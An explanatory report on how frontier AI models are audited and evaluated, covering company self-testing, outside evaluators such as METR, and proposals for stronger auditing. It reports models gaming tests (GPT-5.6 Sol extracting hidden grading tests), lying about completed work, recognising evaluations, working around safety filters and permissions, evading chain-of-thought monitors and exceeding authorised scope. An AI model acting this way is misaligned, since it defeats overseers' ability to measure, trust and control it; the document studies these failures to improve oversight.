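# Safety audits of AI models: current practice and the alternatives proposed by critics

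## What a safety audit of an AI model is

In a safety audit of an AI model, a qualified auditor checks a company's claims about the model's safety, and the systems and practices behind those claims, against stated criteria. The auditor then reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The companies concerned, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that can find flaws in software or explain laboratory methods is useful to engineers and biologists, but could also help someone attack a network or prepare a weapon. The model may also act in ways its developer never intended. Outsiders can seldom judge these risks themselves, because much of the information is confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

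People often use "audit" loosely, for almost any outside test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for rigorous checks by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, and concludes that auditing in this sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. At that time, companies tested their own models and invited some outside organisations, known as evaluators, to test or review a few of them, usually under confidential contracts.

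### The financial audit as a yardstick

A company that sells shares to the public prepares its own accounts, and an accounting firm checks them. In the United States, the firm works under *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors. The auditor must gather enough evidence to form an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture under a recognised set of accounting rules. It then issues an opinion or declares that it cannot give one. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor owes its basic duty to investors and must be independent of the company "both in fact and in appearance", so even an impartial auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt its impartiality. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor's report must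 also state that the accounts are management's responsibility.

Accountants apply the same scheme to subjects other than money. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five elements of any such engagement: a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Most checks of AI models have only some of these elements.

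The three parties in ICAEW's *The five elements* are the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users of the report. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. An evaluation reported only to the team that built the model therefore does not meet the definition, though a confidential report to the company's board could. Some evaluators publish their reports in full. Other evaluators' work reaches the public as a few lines in a system card, the document a company issues with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes do not name the evaluator.

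An AI model is also more awkward to audit than financial accounts, which cover a fixed period, because a company can alter the model, or the software around it, a week after the test.

The widest gap is in the criteria, because no agreed rule sets how much help with a weapon is too much. The nearest thing is the company's own safety framework, a published policy that defines dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each one requires. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The framework is weakest on neutrality, because the company writes it and can rewrite it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes part of the problem in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which attributes the difficulty of comparing results to a lack of technical standards for testing.

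A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign. An AI evaluator generally works with whatever time and access the company grants. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, so readers can at least discount the result.

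Financial auditing has its own problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals their auditors had failed to prevent, as a warning of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. An AI audit could easily produce the same misunderstanding.

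### One claim, several kinds of check

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. People could check that claim in quite different ways.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask the model about laboratory procedures and score its answers, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the model's full ability, so a low score after a few careless prompts is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

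Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies for some years relied mainly on a model's low test scores as proof that it was safe to release, and how quickly that reasoning stopped working. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. A company whose model scores this high needs another argument for releasing it, usually that its safeguards would stop an amateur from getting such help from the model, although the score does not show that the model is dangerous.

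Red-teaming tests that second argument. Specialists try to make the model or its safeguards fail, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. A single success can refute the company's claim. If the team finds no failures, how strongly this supports the claim depends on how skilled the team was and how long it had.

Verification is narrower and confirms one particular fact, such as whether the filter that the company describes is actually running in the product.

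A review examines work someone else has done. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds that bear on the weapon claim. In a methodology review, experts ask whether the test questions capture the steps at which a would-be weapon maker gets stuck, or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the test results to the company's conclusion and look for gaps, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety. They may review a risk report, which is the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, or a safety case, which is a more structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers who only read documents will miss a test that someone ran wrongly, so the Forum also lists replication, in which outsiders run the tests again.

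"Assessment" covers all of these. An audit of the weapon claim would draw on several of them and add what they lack. The auditor would decide in advance who counts as an amateur and how much help is too much, gather evidence beyond what the company selected, and check whether staff follow the company's own policy. The report would state its conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues would also attach one of four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, to show how much confidence the conclusion deserves. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

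The terminology is far from settled. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a draft standard that would start by defining the key terms and separating "evaluation" from "testing". Princeton CITP reported that experts at a workshop of researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton listed better terminology among the field's needs.

### The stage at which the test takes place

A model goes through several versions before its public release, and a test of one version may reveal little about the next. During training, the company saves copies called checkpoints. An early checkpoint has usually not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it is useful for finding out what the model knows about pathogens. Testing it cannot show whether the finished product would share that knowledge with an amateur, and further training may add abilities that the test did not cover.

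The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, often before its public release. The model could already be stolen or do damage inside the company's systems at this stage, so a test just before release comes too late for either risk. Brundage and colleagues add that a company might keep its most dangerous systems for internal use only, in which case a check of public products would miss them.

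The version about to go on sale, with its filters and other safeguards in place, matters most for the claim about amateurs, but evaluators have the least time to test it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. After release anyone can test the product, but companies keep updating it, often without giving evaluators the access they need to update their assessments.

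### Black-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the numbers inside the model and experiment on them, for example by retraining a copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Some arrangements fall in between, such as permission to read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

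The weapon example shows the limits of this approach. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus, it may lack the knowledge, or its safety training may have led it to a vague reply. It may also have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. These three causes can look identical to an auditor who sees only the answer.

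There is some evidence that models respond differently depending on who they think the user is. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. Reading the chain of thought is therefore a less reliable way to detect this recognition than it was. This strengthens the case for examining the model's internals, though it does not prove that doing so would solve the problem.

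### Who does the checking

The developer has the fullest access to the model and knows it best, but it also wants to release it. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a British organisation that runs evaluations for the industry. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, he warned that without hard constraints, a company in a race finds it easy to talk itself into cutting safety work short.

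A company may also hire a firm to fill a gap in its own team, for example with virologists who design a test for it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and notes that it serves more to add expertise or staff than to judge the company's safety claims. A third party, by contrast, is an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer, and it is valuable because it chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion.

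METR is the best-known third party among the nonprofits. Beth Barnes founded it as ARC Evals in 2022, after leaving OpenAI, and it separated from its parent organisation in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has disclosed that this arrangement encourages cordial relations with the companies and that some of its staff have close personal ties to company employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one lead investigator of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to a man who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Under the accountants' standard of independence in appearance,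 ties like these would at least need explaining. The usual explanation is that the field has only a few dozen organisations and that nearly everyone with the necessary skill has had some connection to the companies.

The UK and US governments run their own testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. AISI also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which in 2026 completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators (AISI, 2026).

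Other bodies work mainly on the rules. The Frontier Model Forum represents the developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops standards for auditing, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there. The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluators together, and the AEF-1 standard carries its initials. Speakers from Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and METR took part in its launch.

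Commercial firms have joined them. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as employees. NPR pointed out that Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's products to other companies.

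### Three questions that divide the field

The first dispute is over what the auditor may see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Companies, however, have secrets to protect. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material before publication, but ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose, though that position is hard to defend when the passage might help someone build a weapon.

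Financial auditors answer to investors, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent group to answer to and needs the company's goodwill to see the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry police itself.

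The least settled question is what must happen after a finding. If the auditor of the weapon claim concludes that an amateur could get real help, the company might repair the safeguards, delay the release, or dispute the result and release the model anyway. In late September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, had already told Curi that measures of this kind rest only on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

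## How companies check their own models

Companies do most of the testing of their own frontier models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two. They are the same model, with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users.

An internal check runs roughly in this order. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability in its safety framework. Staff test the model, try to draw out its full ability, and compare the result with the threshold. They then test the safeguards, someone with authority decides whether to release the model, and the company publishes an account of the findings. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, illustrates these steps.

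### Thresholds and tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, the more serious level, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace its own scientists and engineers, and whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's development for a sustained period. For misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, Anthropic rates the overall risk in words, such as "low".

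Companies can test versions of a model that customers never see, such as a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. For the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used human-run evaluations and automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences. A model might underperform on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no case of this in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1.

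### Comparing the result with the threshold

Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its reasoning is that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This comparison saves time, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

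Anthropic had used a similar argument for Opus 5 in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted it, provided that a cheaper and somewhat faster model does not change the answer.

Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 to be as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, but far from able to replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of research due to AI. The company says external testing was consistent with this view. The evaluator METR (2026) tested the model's research abilities, but states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

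Mowshowitz complains that recent models score too high on Anthropic's autonomy tests for the tests to tell them apart, so the company relies on judgement instead. Its judgement of Opus 4.6, in February 2026, rested partly on a survey of its own employees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR later pointed out that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

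A company does not always count a score in the danger range as crossing a threshold. Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but they leave open whether the model crossed the threshold.

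In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic said it had rated the misalignment risk from Fable 5 as very low and reported no new concerning traits in Opus 5. By September it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5. Scheduled tests did not prompt the change, which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

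### Testing the safeguards

Because Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and 5.1. In cybersecurity, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every test in the card, but Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. Testers also looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safeguards, and found no evidence of any of critical severity. For now, Anthropic has still set its classifiers, which screen requests and answers, to block more than necessary. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

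Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without these extra protections. It helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic therefore depends more on its filters than on the model's refusals when the model works as an agent. The company acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every failure before release.

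### The decision and the published account

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes Anthropic's process for checking its models as of February 2026. A team called Takeoff Intel runs the tests, and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises its findings. The work then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei can decide as he likes.

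Anthropic publishes its reasoning in two kinds of document. A system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all of the company's models, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must also discuss how that model affects the latest risk report.

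Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on the arguments not all failing for the same reason. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists one possible shared reason, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, its tests of both earlier and current models could be misleading.

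Anthropic also claims that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if the model were misaligned. It is least confident about misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe in that case. Readers who want the full argument behind the one-word rating for Opus 5.5 have to start with this report, although it concentrates on Mythos 5 and another model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

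### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets named levels of ability. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants, as OpenAI explained when it began preparing for such models. The next level is Critical, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

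- It finds flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from nothing more than a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Staff had obtained the results within the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before, in *Path to Astra*.

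Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protected area to run commands on the computer, and gave an ordinary user account full control.

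Whether a browser, an operating system and V8 count as "many" systems is debatable, and OpenAI chose the cautious reading. The rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards during development and before launch. The company judged in the same document that it had them, so the rating did not stop the release. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters supplement the model's own refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

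OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face. Staff gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This may mean that Astra keeps to its limits, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same score.

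OpenAI gives Astra a level with two written conditions, whereas Anthropic reports that it sees no indication of new offensive abilities in Opus 5.5. A reader cannot tell from these conclusions how much the two models differ.

### When one model tests another

People cannot read enough conversations to find rare behaviour, so companies increasingly have models run the tests. This is called automated auditing, although it is an evaluation rather than an audit. Staff describe a situation they are worried about, such as an assistant finding evidence of fraud. One model then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, including the files and tools, while the model under test responds. Another model scores the conversation for signs of deception, misuse or disobedience.

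Anthropic's version, the automated behavioural audit, covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. In a containment evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said that every attempt was low in severity and that the model had reported each one itself. The underlying rate matters as much as the improvement, because a fall from 20% of runs to 3% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.03% would both be reductions of 85%.

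A simulation covers only the situations someone thought to include. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that its testing still has limits. It also monitors real use inside the company as a partial cross-check. This monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester, however, saw the same model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

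Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company also asks Claude to review the alignment assessment and publishes the review, which may catch errors but is hardly independent.

### The case for checking in-house

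A company's own staff can examine evidence that outsiders seldom see. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's researchers went through the training data, examined the model's internal workings and watched how employees used it. METR, an outside evaluator, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 through the interface that software developers use. Staff can also begin checking a model during training, well before there is a finished version to give outsiders.

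Companies can also act quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and Astra's early results as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company held back one large training run until 28 August.

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best evidence that an internal check can lead a company to drop a commercial plan, but it is a single case, and outsiders cannot know how often companies have accepted similar results.

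### Thresholds the company can rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The new version relied less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also weakened the company's earlier commitment to pause. Part of this change can reasonably be defended, since a pass-or-fail threshold is of little use once models have saturated the tests behind it, but an overall assessment gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

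Version 3.3 later changed the threshold for novel weapons that Anthropic applied to Opus 5.5. Under the old wording, a model crossed it if it could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. Now the model must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a strictly harder threshold to reach, and points out that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy but as a clarification in the system card. He also disputes the reasoning, arguing that a shortage of top virologists is only one of many obstacles to making a new weapon, and that a model that lowered the others could still be dangerous. Anthropic applied the new test when it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, reasoning that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. It is unclear from the card's summary whether Opus 5.5 would also have fallen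 below the threshold under the old wording.

Companies learn more about a threat over time, and a threshold written years in advance may be wrong. They also learn how their next model is performing. When a company changes a threshold shortly before a model might reach it, outsiders have no good way to tell which of these prompted the change.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned.

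| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The leading companies did best in the areas where they had published the most. The index credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of AI research ability and misalignment, and OpenAI with broad testing by outsiders. It is more critical of how companies act on test results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions.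 At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not establish who can stop a release against the wishes of top executives.

The letter grades are averages of expert opinion. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A company can lose marks for good work it never described in public. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's pauses over the summer or the release of Opus 5.5. The finding about decision-making authority is more reliable than the grades because readers can check it against the companies' own frameworks.

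### An audit department that reports to the board

Banks and publicly traded companies usually have an internal audit department that checks whether the rest of the organisation manages its risks properly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that assurance at frontier AI companies consisted mainly of technical tests and security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance, wider company controls or compliance with the safety frameworks.

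Under one proposal, an internal audit department would report directly to the board, so that the executives who want to release a model do not control what the board hears about it. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on where the risks are greatest, and the board would approve it. A European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets the companies decide what form this assurance takes.

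The auditors would work at three levels. For the model, they might check whether Anthropic's biologists had tried hard enough to overcome the weaknesses that kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2. For the surrounding systems, they might send forbidden cybersecurity requests to the live product and see whether the filters and the rerouting to Opus 4.8 worked. For governance, they could find out who approved the new wording of the threshold and whether they had already seen test results for the next model. Gomez and colleagues consider checks of the model the most direct, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Governance changes more slowly, so a check of it stays valid for longer and costs less.

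Auditors who can read code and logs will find more, but each additional person with access is a security risk. An outside firm looks more independent than employees do, but the company must share its secrets with that firm. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists and gives them different levels of access. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, which makes an annual audit cycle look slow, but more frequent audits would take up the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who doubted that an internal audit department could stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

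Gomez and colleagues base their argument on auditing standards and published research rather than a trial at an AI company. Even if the department worked as they intend, it would report to a board that could still approve the release, and outsiders would learn its findings only if the company chose to publish them.

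## How outside evaluators test a model before release

The agreement between an outside evaluator and a company determines what the evaluator can see and what it may publish. METR described both terms in June 2026 when it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model.

### METR's agreement with OpenAI

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied:

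- access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, both through the interface that software developers use
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a METR questionnaire about key claims on risk.

A helpful-only model, also called "railfree", has no filters and does not refuse requests. The raw chain of thought can show whether the model set out to cheat.

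OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation before it was published. Under an informal understanding, they would check for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it warns that OpenAI still had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

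### One test with three results

METR ran the model on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks, and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by how long a person typically needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, here 50%. A ten-hour horizon means METR predicts that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

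This method works only if a success shows that the model can do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

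| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method has a flaw. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because the model might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats skill at breaking the test as skill at writing software, and it puts the result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. With little evidence of where the model's success rate drops to half, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

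METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats, so the rate may not be a stable property of the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK's AISI saw a different pattern in its cybersecurity tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for the older GPT-5.5.

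METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. The inference is reasonable, but METR relied partly on evidence from the company whose model it was evaluating.

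OpenAI summarised METR's work in a paragraph of the system card and linked to the full post. The summary mentioned the unusual amount of cheating and METR's doubts about the measurement, but none of the three figures. OpenAI suggested that the cheating may be a side effect of training the model to follow instructions and to persist with difficult tasks.

### What companies ask outsiders to do

METR's work was an independent evaluation, in which outsiders apply their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists this as one of three kinds of outside work, along with methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

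Evaluators tend to specialise. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested it for deception. AISI and CAISI also took part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

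OpenAI used methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff retrained the model for harmful uses to find out how dangerous others could make it. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside assessors, and changed the final experiment in response to their advice. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge how much the review achieved.

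In expert probing, specialists try the model on work they know well and answer survey questions about its performance. For GPT-5, biologists devised their own scenarios, ran them on a version that never refuses, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The biologists estimated the benefit to novices, so their scores are weaker evidence than an uplift study, which measures that benefit with real novices.

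The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). "Confirmation" means checking tests the developer has already run, "robustness" means applying different methods or attacking the safeguards, and "supplementation" means adding outside experts or staff. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. The developer decides how close the model is to a threshold, and therefore how much outside testing it gets.

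### Matching the test to the claim

Much of the skill in evaluating a model is in designing the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing before they choose a set-up.

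To test what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might plausibly have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much the set-up can matter. In one test, the model was asked to get genetic sequences past the screening that commercial DNA suppliers use. The version intended for launch refused outright, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. An evaluator with access only to the launch version would have learned that the refusal worked, but not how well the model could do the task.

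Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text), models' performance on simulated network attacks improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators present a result like this as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Evaluators comparing two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as a good example. A common harness makes scores comparable but may not bring out the best in every model, so OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is sensible, although it gives the company some influence over how outsiders test its product. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on drawing out the model's full ability but kept control of its own methods.

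To support a claim that safeguards will hold, testers need to try the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount within a stated budget. If they try only simple prompts, they can't show that the safeguards would resist stronger attacks.

OpenAI also lists problems that can spoil a score:

- The model exploits a shortcut in the test and gets credit for work it has not done.
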